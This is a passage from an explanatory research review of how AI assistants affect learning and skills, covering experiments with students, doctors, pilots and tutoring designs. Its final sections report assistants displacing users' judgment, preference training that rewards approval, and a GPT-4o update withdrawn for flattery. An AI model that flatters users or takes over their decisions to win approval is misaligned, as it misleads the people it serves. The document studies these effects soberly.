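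Most of these experiments tested people within minutes, though a few tested them later. A small difference measured that early may reflect tiredness or annoyance, and a large one may soon fade.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students wrote a program with AI and 26 without. On a quiz about their own work immediately afterwards, the students without AI scored 53% and those with it scored 41%. The gap was the same 48 hours later, so the students with AI had taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. Of the students with AI, 41% couldn't recall a single line of the code they had just submitted, compared with 4% of the others.

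*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises the experiment with the longest delay before testing, which Barcaui ran with 120 undergraduates. On a surprise test 45 days later, students who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in traditional ways.

| Study | Delay | Unaided performance of people who had used AI |
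| --- | --- | --- |
| Lira and colleagues (cover letters) | 1 day | Better, by about as much as at first |
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (recall of own code) | 2 days | Worse, by about as much as at first |
| Contractor and Reyes (new topics) | 1 week | Better, by about three-quarters as much as at first |
| Barcaui (coursework) | 45 days | Worse, by 11 percentage points |

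Both gains and losses can therefore outlast the session. But in the first three studies people used AI only once, so those studies can't show what happens when someone uses it every day.

The evidence on repeated use is less well controlled. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which talking to an AI helped people judge whether claims were true, but they became less accurate over time at judging new claims without it. The study had no comparison group, so the decline may have happened because people lost interest or because the later claims were harder.

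*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of records from a commercial maths-learning platform, covering nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It concludes that AI reduced the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. Nobody assigned students to use AI at random, so the estimates rely on differences in how easily AI could do a problem and whether someone was supervising the student. But the support workers who did well during outages had used their system for months, so repeated use doesn't always leave people less able.

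An employer could test for never-skilling by giving some trainee accountants an assistant from their first day and others only after a year. At the end of the second year, both groups would build and check loan tables without the assistant. If the trainees who started with it had caught up, the losses in these short experiments would matter much less.

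## Whether skilled people lose skills they already had

An accountant who has built loan tables for 20 years can lose that skill, unlike a trainee who never learned it. There is less evidence on this kind of deskilling than on learning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill, and later studies did not find the same loss. Research on older automation covers longer periods, but few of those studies tested the same people before and after.

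### Worry about skills

In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses said they were concerned about deskilling. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the US in March 2026 for Wolters Kluwer, which sells medical reference tools.

These figures measure only how worried respondents were, because they were asked "How concerned are you about deskilling?" and nobody tested their skills. Some may have been thinking of colleagues or the next generation. In the same survey, Wolters Kluwer (2026) found that 73% of clinicians felt at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without looking it up. Since 74% were concerned about deskilling, at least 47% must have been both confident and concerned.

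The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports a higher figure, 88% of 1,692 physicians, but that includes those who were only "mildly" concerned about losing skills. Physicians with less than ten years in practice were more concerned.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

The only study with direct evidence is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge these doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

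*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. The AI marked suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Because the centres were in a trial, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. This let the researchers compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

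The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, but doctors found so few that the study could have missed quite a large drop.

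### What else could explain the drop

The Polish study compared results before and after AI was introduced but had no comparison group of similar clinics without AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. If the rate at such clinics had fallen from 28% to 23% over the same winter, AI could explain only about one point of the Polish drop.

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time. Osmani also points out that new technology often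 brings workflow changes, which the study didn't measure.

The patients may have differed too. Those who came later were slightly younger and more often male, which the researchers could adjust for, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy. Chance may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest drops, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall on their own.

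The results from days with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Detection would have fallen both with and without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were more rushed. But deskilling could produce the same pattern if the doctors were searching less carefully whether or not they had the AI, and the AI only partly made up for this.

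Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as making sure they have seen the whole lining of the bowel.

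A doctor who misses adenomas out of habit, having stopped looking as hard, may need only a reminder, while one who has forgotten what to look for needs retraining. The harm to the patient is the same either way. In a reply to the letters, three of the study's researchers call the study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials. A randomised crossover trial, in which some doctors start with AI and others without it before the groups swap, would address most of these objections.

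### When the AI is taken away

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after their use of AI. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which can be measured without laboratory tests.

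| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors no longer use AI.

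This is the most direct evidence on recovery, but it is weak. The researchers didn't measure unaided work during the months with AI, so they can't tell whether detection fell and then recovered or never fell at all. They also can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a change between a drop of about five points and a rise of about two, a range that overlaps with the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer after the AI was gone, and the less experienced group as a whole had gained over a year of practice by then, which could hide a loss.

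A Japanese study casts doubt on the idea that skill declines while people are using AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years. Its doctors worked both with and without AI, as the Polish doctors did, but their detection rate without it did not fall. Doctors who started with high rates improved. The study covered 4,712 colonoscopies and, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors.

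Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve with experience, which could hide some deskilling. The hospital also didn't assign patients to rooms at random. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura says that the studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods for a firm conclusion. The Polish result may be real, but nobody has yet reproduced it in a stronger study.

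### Pilots, drivers and accountants

Pilots have relied on automation for decades, and researchers can test them safely in simulators. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised. They struggled more with keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments.

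If office skills behave the same way, an accountant who relies on an assistant might still be able to type a loan formula but forget to ask when the payments are due. That would be worrying for the judgment view, because catching errors depends on that kind of thinking.

Even the physical skill of flying by hand needs practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. This suggests pilots can keep or regain the skill by using it, though the study compared different pilots and didn't retrain anyone.

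Satellite navigation gives some evidence about ordinary users. In *Habitual use of Global Positioning System negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had worse spatial memory when finding their own way. People with a poor memory for places might use it more, so the researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later. Spatial memory had declined most in those who had used satellite navigation most in the meantime. That fits deskilling, but 13 people are very few, and something else could have affected both their memory and their use of satellite navigation.

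The closest case to the accountant comes from a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), they studied accountants who had used an automated system that didn't use AI for more than ten years. When their employer took the system away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covers one group, but it is easier to attribute this loss to automation than a three-month change in detection rates, because the accountants had once known how to do the work.

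### Calculators

People have given up some skills without much regret. Few adults can now work out a square root on paper, and many would struggle with long division. Teachers worried that calculators would also weaken pupils' basic arithmetic, and researchers ran dozens of experiments to test whether they did.

In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined 54 of these studies in a meta-analysis. When pupils could use calculators in both lessons and tests, their calculation and problem-solving improved. When they could use them only in lessons, the results were mixed, but calculator use did not hold back their skills. An earlier review of 79 studies, by Hembree and Dessart in 1986, had found one exception in the fourth grade (age nine or ten), where regular calculator use seemed to hinder average pupils' basic skills.

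Most of these pupils were also still learning to calculate on paper. The studies therefore show that a tool can do little harm when used alongside ordinary teaching, but they don't show that adults who stop calculating keep the skill. Those adults probably lose it, but this seldom matters, because a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong and an adult who can still estimate will notice most typing mistakes.

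### Which losses are costly

*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a 2026 health conference where the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalled worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix a problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This is one surgeon's recollection, and it doesn't cover how patients fared before the technology caught up. But it shows that a skill can become less valuable as well as less common.

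The harm from losing a skill depends on how often the tool fails or is unavailable. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that using AI also lowers doctors' unaided detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, and that turning it on adds 8.1 points to the lower rate. Doctors would then detect adenomas in 30.5% of patients with AI, 2.1 points above their old rate, but would fall 6 points below that rate whenever it was off. The clinic would detect adenomas in more patients than before only if the AI was on for more than about 74% of them. If the real drop in skill was 2 points instead of 6, that threshold would be about 25%.

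This calculation combines results from different doctors, and finding more adenomas may not prevent cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancer cases or deaths. Still, the same reasoning applies to an accountant whose assistant is available all but one day a year. If that day were the only problem, forgetting how to build a loan table would do very little harm, since the work could usually wait.

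Losing a skill is more serious if people can't tell when the tool has failed. A driver whose satellite navigation stops working knows at once and can ask for directions, but nothing alerts a doctor when both they and the AI miss an adenoma. So losing a skill can do harm even when the assistant is always available, if people needed that skill to notice its errors.

Some skills also support others. People can give up long division and lose little else, but without any feel for numbers they can't tell whether a loan payment is plausible. Pilots who lose track of their position may make poor decisions about fuel or weather even if they handle the controls well.

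It also matters whether anyone else will check the result. The borrower can check against the lender's figure, so forgetting a half-remembered formula does them almost no harm. An accountant who signs off a company's loan schedule may be the last person to look at it before the company borrows millions. If several of these conditions hold, the accountant has good reason to stay in practice even though the assistant is usually faster and more accurate.

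van de Sande and colleagues argue that shifting skills to a tool becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve what people need when the tool is absent, working poorly or misleading them. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with it switched off, much like the short spells of manual control that Bainbridge suggested. An accounting firm could do the same by having its reviewers build an occasional loan table without the assistant and look for planted errors in others. Their scores would show which skills were fading before a client found out.

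## Whether assistants designed to teach leave users more able

An accounting firm can keep its reviewers in practice by having them sometimes work without the assistant, but nobody arranges this for a person at home. Supporters of the education view would build the practice into the assistant by having it give hints instead of answers or leave users the steps worth learning. Experiments in schools suggest that such designs can avoid most of the harm an ordinary chatbot does to learning. There is much less evidence that they leave people more able than practising without AI would.

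### Hints instead of answers

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 high-school students different kinds of help with maths practice. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students attended a large school in Turkey, and the experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the semester's maths. Some students practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Afterwards, everyone took an exam without AI.

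| Help during practice | Practice grades, compared with students without AI | Exam grades, compared with students without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

GPT Tutor more than doubled students' practice grades, but according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students who had practised on their own did just as well on the exam. A parent who saw only the practice grades might have overestimated how much the tutor had helped their child. Its hints presumably supplied steps that students had to find for themselves on the exam.

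Whether this counts as a success depends on what students would otherwise have done. GPT Tutor protected them from a substantial loss compared with using ordinary ChatGPT, but it gained them nothing on the exam compared with practising from the textbook.

A loss like the one with GPT Base may also happen outside experiments. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. They estimate that after students started using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so this estimate is less reliable than the one from the Turkish experiment.

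### Who decides when to help

A tutor can also control when it helps. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes an experiment in which more than 200 chess students trained on an AI platform for 12 weeks. The platform automatically gave all the students tips at key moments, but one of the two groups also had a button they could click for help whenever they wanted. Poulidis, one of the researchers, explains that some tips revealed the recommended move, the idea behind it and how play might continue.

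Students without the button improved by 64%, compared with 30% for those with it. The students with the button had done better during the training games, so the practice results were again misleading.

They also played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, that would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%. Their actual gain was even smaller, which suggests that they also learned less from each game.

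The students knew they were relying on the AI too much. Many said that clicking the button made training feel less rewarding, yet their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. This is a problem for anyone who would let users decide how much help to take, because these students had joined a 12-week course to get better at chess and, on reflection, would hardly have endorsed relying on the AI this much.

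Students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less from having the button, though they still lost something. Being better at chess did not reduce the loss.

The experiment compared two ways of giving AI help and had no group that trained without AI help, so it doesn't show that the automatic tips taught players more than ordinary chess practice would have. Removing the button is also easier in a chess course than in a spreadsheet, where users can open another chatbot.

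### Showing people how they use the assistant

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's habits without taking any help away. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then solved six alone. During practice, most had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if they asked.

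After each problem, some people saw feedback on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice about their own understanding. The feedback didn't include advice to use the assistant less. Others earned points for each correct answer. They got 10 points if they had asked for guidance or hadn't asked for help, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value.

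| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Test problems solved alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues conclude that feedback reduced requests for answers and improved test performance. Together, the two groups that got feedback scored about 66% on the test, compared with about 60% for the two AI groups that didn't. But this difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.030), and the low score of the group that got points alone widens it. In the simpler comparison, the difference between feedback (67%) and AI only (62%) could easily be due to chance.

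People who got feedback did about as well as those who never had AI. So even if the effect is real, the feedback mainly preserved what people might otherwise have lost. The points discouraged people from using the assistant at all, even for guidance, and didn't improve their scores.

The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a habit. About 38% of people with feedback asked for a complete answer at least once, almost the same share as in the AI-only group. But once people had asked for one, they asked for the next one 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it.

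The assistant's default behaviour may have mattered more than either addition. People in the AI-only group scored only 3 points below those without AI, a difference well within chance, and fewer than 40% ever asked for a complete answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, where answers were easier to get, most people said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. Having to ask for the answer may be enough to make some people try first. However, everyone in the new experiment also saw the correct solution after each problem and knew that a test without AI was coming.

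A spreadsheet could show similar feedback, such as "You asked for the finished formula in eight of your last ten loan tables." A trainee accountant might take this as a warning, and someone happy to delegate could turn it off, so the assistant wouldn't have to guess which users want to learn.

### Tutors in a university and in middle schools

The most impressive result for an AI tutor comes from *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), a trial by Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard. Physics students had one lesson in class and another with an AI tutor, in random order. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time.

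The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students work on problems together while the teacher gives feedback. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette that the course was already "very, very well taught". KQED reports that Kestin gave the tutor the same activities and feedback notes as the class. The tutor was instructed to encourage students to think and try for themselves before it revealed an answer.

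But Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, point out that students took the test immediately after the lessons, so nobody knows how much they retained. The trial also compared the tutor with a class, not with students working through the same activities and notes on their own, so some of the benefit may have come from good materials and working at their own pace.

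In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a much longer trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, a website for practising maths, during daily sessions for students who were behind. The site came with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions and withholds answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which often included other maths software.

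Over two school years, the programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation would add 0.14, enough to move an average student past about six in every 100 peers. Human tutoring adds about 0.3 on average, enough to pass about 12 in 100. But intensive tutoring programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student per year, compared with about $15 for this one.

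Khanmigo may have contributed little to the gain. No group in the trial used Khan Academy without it, so Oreopoulos and Low compared their results with other researchers' estimates for Khan Academy alone. The gain per hour of practice was about the same, so the practice alone could explain the results. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one and doesn't rule out some benefit from Khanmigo.

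Students seldom used Khanmigo, so they could hardly have learned much from it. Although 96% tried it at least once, the typical student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly one- or two-word replies or clicks on suggested prompts.

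Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the main obstacle is getting students to use the tutor. Khan Academy has since redesigned the site so that Khanmigo starts automatically. But other studies they cite cast doubt on whether more use would be enough. On a reading platform for younger pupils, human tutors got children to use the software more without improving their reading. And in a small experiment that required some students to consult an AI tutor after mistakes, AI help made students more accurate on the next question but had only a small and uncertain effect on a test a week later.

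Students have gained more in some trials where the conversation was part of the lesson. In Ghana, pupils who used a maths tutor over WhatsApp in two school sessions a week gained about 0.36 standard deviations. In five UK schools, an online platform opened a chat whenever a student's answer revealed a misconception. An AI model drafted the messages and a human tutor checked them. These students did at least as well as those with human tutors alone.

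Written hints can help people learn without any conversation. In an experiment with 274 people, reported in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), those who got maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, and those who got no help improved by about 2%. This is one of the few results in which people with AI help clearly learned more than people practising alone.

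### How much help is too much

Learners get stuck or give up when a tutor gives too little help, and reach the answer without practising when it gives too much. In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study tutoring software, named this problem the assistance dilemma.

In the chess experiment, help did the most harm when students asked for it on problems that were difficult but within their ability, and little harm when the problem was trivial or far too hard. The researchers called the difficult but manageable problems the "zone of proximal development", a term from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Glessmer (2026) objects that another name would have been better, because Vygotsky was writing about what people can do with guidance from adults or more capable peers. Many teachers call effort on such problems "productive struggle".

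A simple calculation shows why the middle matters. Let s be the learner's chance of solving a problem alone, and suppose that the more certain they are to solve it, the less it can teach them. If what it can teach is proportional to 1 − s, then giving them the answer costs them, on average,

s(1 − s)

The penalty for revealing an answer is about 0.05 for a problem the user would solve 95% of the time. It is about five times as large, 0.25, for a problem they would solve half the time, and 0.02 for one they would solve 2% of the time. The formula leaves out anything they might learn from reading the answer, which could make help with a very hard problem worthwhile.

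A tutor needs an estimate of s to use this. Khan Academy can get one from a student's test scores, and a chess platform can get one from past games. An assistant in a spreadsheet usually gets a single request, with no information about the user's ability.

The same help can therefore benefit some learners and hold back others. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) describes a five-week experiment with 121 physics students. Low-achieving students did much better with compulsory AI hints, while high-achieving students gained nothing and became worse at managing their own learning.

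Withholding help also has drawbacks. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that it can demotivate weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and that users find ways around the restrictions. Richardson and colleagues describe a small study in which people learned less from a chatbot that only asked guiding questions than from one that answered everything, because most of those given the guiding questions stopped engaging with the chatbot.

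Teachers often deal with the dilemma by fading their help, or giving less of it as the learner improves. For a trainee's first loan table, an assistant could build the formula and explain each part. For the next, a loan of $12,000 at 9% over three years, it could leave the trainee to work out the monthly rate of 0.75% and the 36 payments. After that, it could stay silent until the trainee had calculated the monthly payment, then say whether the result matched its own answer of $381.60. If the trainee began making mistakes, the assistant could return to the previous level of help.

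In productive failure, unlike fading, students try to solve a problem before anyone has taught them how. *DIY productive failure*, a study of a university biology course, notes that researchers have rarely compared this method with good active teaching. Someone who has never seen a loan formula may learn more from an explanation than from half an hour of guessing.

Learners also influence how much of the work they do themselves. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who thought aloud to an assistant tended to do better later without it, and those who asked directly for what they wanted tended to do worse. As with the programmers Shen and Tamkin observed, people chose how to use the assistant, so the results may partly reflect differences between the people themselves.

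### Guidance in ordinary software

Almost none of this evidence comes from software that people use to get other work done. The main exception is an experiment by Khurana and colleagues, in which 20 people used Google Sheets and Figma with both AutoCopilot, which is fully automatic, and GuidedCopilot, which guides users. One task was to find the five best-selling products and chart their sales by region, and another was to design a web page.

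| | AutoCopilot | GuidedCopilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of the Sheets tasks completed | 35% | 88.5% |
| Average share of the Figma tasks completed | 20% | 55% |
| People who fully completed the Sheets tasks | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| People who fully completed the Figma tasks | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Trial-and-error attempts by all participants | 192 | 89 |

Most people also felt more in control with GuidedCopilot (18 of 20 in Sheets and 16 in Figma), and 16 said it helped them learn the steps better. Six preferred AutoCopilot, mostly men who worked in computing and said it saved them time. One participant over 55 also preferred it because they had little patience for experimenting. The time savings were self-reported, and many others lost time with AutoCopilot because they had to undo what it did.

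These results are weak evidence about delegation to a good assistant, because AutoCopilot was a poor one. It matched each request to ready-made functions and often failed when a request had several parts. For example, when asked to colour the quantities above 40 in one column, it might colour the whole sheet. GuidedCopilot made mistakes too, but its users had instructions for continuing by hand. The experiment therefore shows that guidance is valuable when automation fails. Current assistants handle requests with several parts far better, and many of the people who preferred guidance might have preferred an assistant that finished the chart in ten seconds.

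Khurana and colleagues also did not test what people could do without either assistant. In later tasks, about half of the participants used something they had learned from GuidedCopilot, such as how to create a frame in Figma. That is encouraging, but those tasks came in the same one-hour session. The experiments on the illusion of understanding showed that feeling you have learned something is weak evidence that you have.

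Khurana and colleagues also tried a simple form of fading with ten people in Adobe Photoshop. A researcher watched each person's progress and skipped instructions for steps they had already done. The experienced users liked this, and the beginners liked being able to go back. Automating the researcher's part is harder, because the software has to recognise what a user has done and whether they understood it.

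In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), by contrast, programmers rated a general AI assistant as more helpful than TestCompass, a tool that advises on how to test code but leaves the writing to the user. Yet the tests they produced with the general assistant did not cover a significantly larger share of the requirements than those produced with TestCompass. Neither group reported consistent gains in knowledge or confidence. This experiment also lasted a single session, and the programmers were not tested afterwards.

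### Learning to check

Supporters of the judgment view want people to get better at spotting wrong answers, which requires a different kind of teaching. Trattner finds no study that settles whether checking claims with AI makes people better at checking new ones without it.

Trattner proposes an experiment with four groups. One sees the AI's verdict first. Another sees the evidence, has to make a judgment, and only then sees the verdict. The third practises checking claims without AI, and the fourth does something unrelated. After a delay, everyone judges new claims without AI. The effect of one kind of practice, c, compared with another, k, is then the average of

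Y(c) − Y(k)

where Y is how accurately a person would judge the new claims after that kind of practice.

The choice of comparison group can reverse the conclusion. Suppose people who practised with the AI's verdicts later judge 63% of new claims correctly, compared with 60% for those who did something unrelated and 70% for those who practised alone. The AI group learned something, but scored 7 percentage points lower than the group that practised alone. A company could truthfully advertise the gain over the unrelated activity and leave out the comparison with practising alone.

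Each existing study answers only part of the question. The four-week study by Rani and colleagues tested people without AI but had no comparison group. Liao and Sundar found that people trusted a misleading assistant less when the interface had them check its claims, but they measured trust only while people were using the assistant. A two-wave study that Trattner uses as an illustration did not establish whether different ways of presenting the AI's help had different effects later.

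Contrastive explanations, which explain why the AI's choice is better than the one the person would probably have made, seem worth trying. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who received them during an exercise-recommendation task made better decisions alone straight afterwards. An assistant might tell a borrower, "You may be expecting $384.73, which is right if you pay at the start of each month. Your agreement says the end, so the payment is $386.66." This works only if the assistant reads the agreement correctly and guesses the right misconception, and nobody has tested whether people remember such explanations weeks later.

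### Adults who did not ask for a lesson

Someone had set aside time for the students in these trials to learn, chosen suitable problems and planned a test. The adults in the experiment by Maier and colleagues had most of these conditions too, and no other work to finish. Most software users lack these conditions. An adult who opens a spreadsheet at night to see whether they can afford a car, for example, has none of them.

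An assistant designed to teach will therefore probably benefit such people less. Even the chess students, who wanted to learn, gave in to convenience. Students in compulsory maths sessions consulted Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake, and an adult in a hurry is unlikely to use a teaching feature more often.

The harm from skipped practice probably carries over more readily, at least to adults who need the skill, such as trainee accountants. But some adults learn at work even when the assistant isn't designed to teach, as the support staff did. Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which senior patent lawyers did better work alone after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers already knew enough to see what was good about a draft. If so, the people who most need to learn from an assistant's finished work are the least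 able to, and hints and fading would help them most.

An employer can supply much of what is missing by giving trainees an hour a week with the assistant in a hint-only mode, choosing loan tables slightly beyond what they can do, and having them build one without help at the end of the month.

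## What users choose, and what products are rewarded for

An employer can require trainees to spend an hour a week with an assistant that gives only hints, but a spreadsheet maker can only offer a teaching feature and decide whether to keep it if few people use it. Records of ordinary use show that people hand over a lot of work to assistants, though how much depends heavily on the product. People also tend to approve of conversations in which an assistant may be displacing their own judgment.

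### Conversations in which the assistant takes over

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales: whether the conversation could give the user false beliefs, whether the user was handing over moral judgments, and whether they were handing over decisions or actions that depend on their own values. In one severe pattern, people asked Claude what to text a romantic interest, sent its words almost unchanged and came back for the next message, sometimes over 100 exchanges.

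Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health were rated moderate or severe, but under 1% of those about software development were.

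These figures are approximate. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The ratings also mostly describe what could happen to the user. Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They consider both percentages lower bounds, because people who regret sending a message may never tell the assistant.

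The study is about judgment and doesn't measure skill. Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as disempowerment unless people need that skill to see their situation accurately or act on their values. Someone with satellite navigation can forget how to steer by the stars without losing any control over their life.

### Training on approval

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations classed as moderate or severe on any of the three scales received a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. Users seem to mark an assistant down for this kind of harm only when they notice it.

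Companies use people's preferences to train assistants. Typically, they train a preference model to predict which of several replies people would like best, then reward the assistant for replies that score highly. This can turn a slight preference into a fixed habit. Suppose 90% of users approve when the assistant fills in the cell and 80% approve when it walks them through the formula. Most people are happy with either, but an assistant trained only to maximise approval would fill in the cell every time. Training would not reward the walk-through for what it helped a trainee do a month later, because nobody rates it then.

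That inference holds only if people approved because the assistant took over. They may instead have liked its warmth, or been grateful for any help in a crisis. People also chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply to the same message. But the pattern held in every subject area, so it doesn't simply reflect which topics attract high ratings.

It also assumes that approval outweighs everything else in training, but companies now train on written principles too, such as Claude's constitution. Sharma and colleagues tested this step with 360 invented prompts that encouraged an assistant to take over. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the best. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as randomly picked ones, so in this test the preference model neither favoured nor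 penalised taking over.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable GPT-4o update. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. This is evidence that rewarding approval can encourage flattery, but neither OpenAI's account nor the study by Sharma and colleagues tested whether it also trains assistants to stop teaching.

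### How often people delegate

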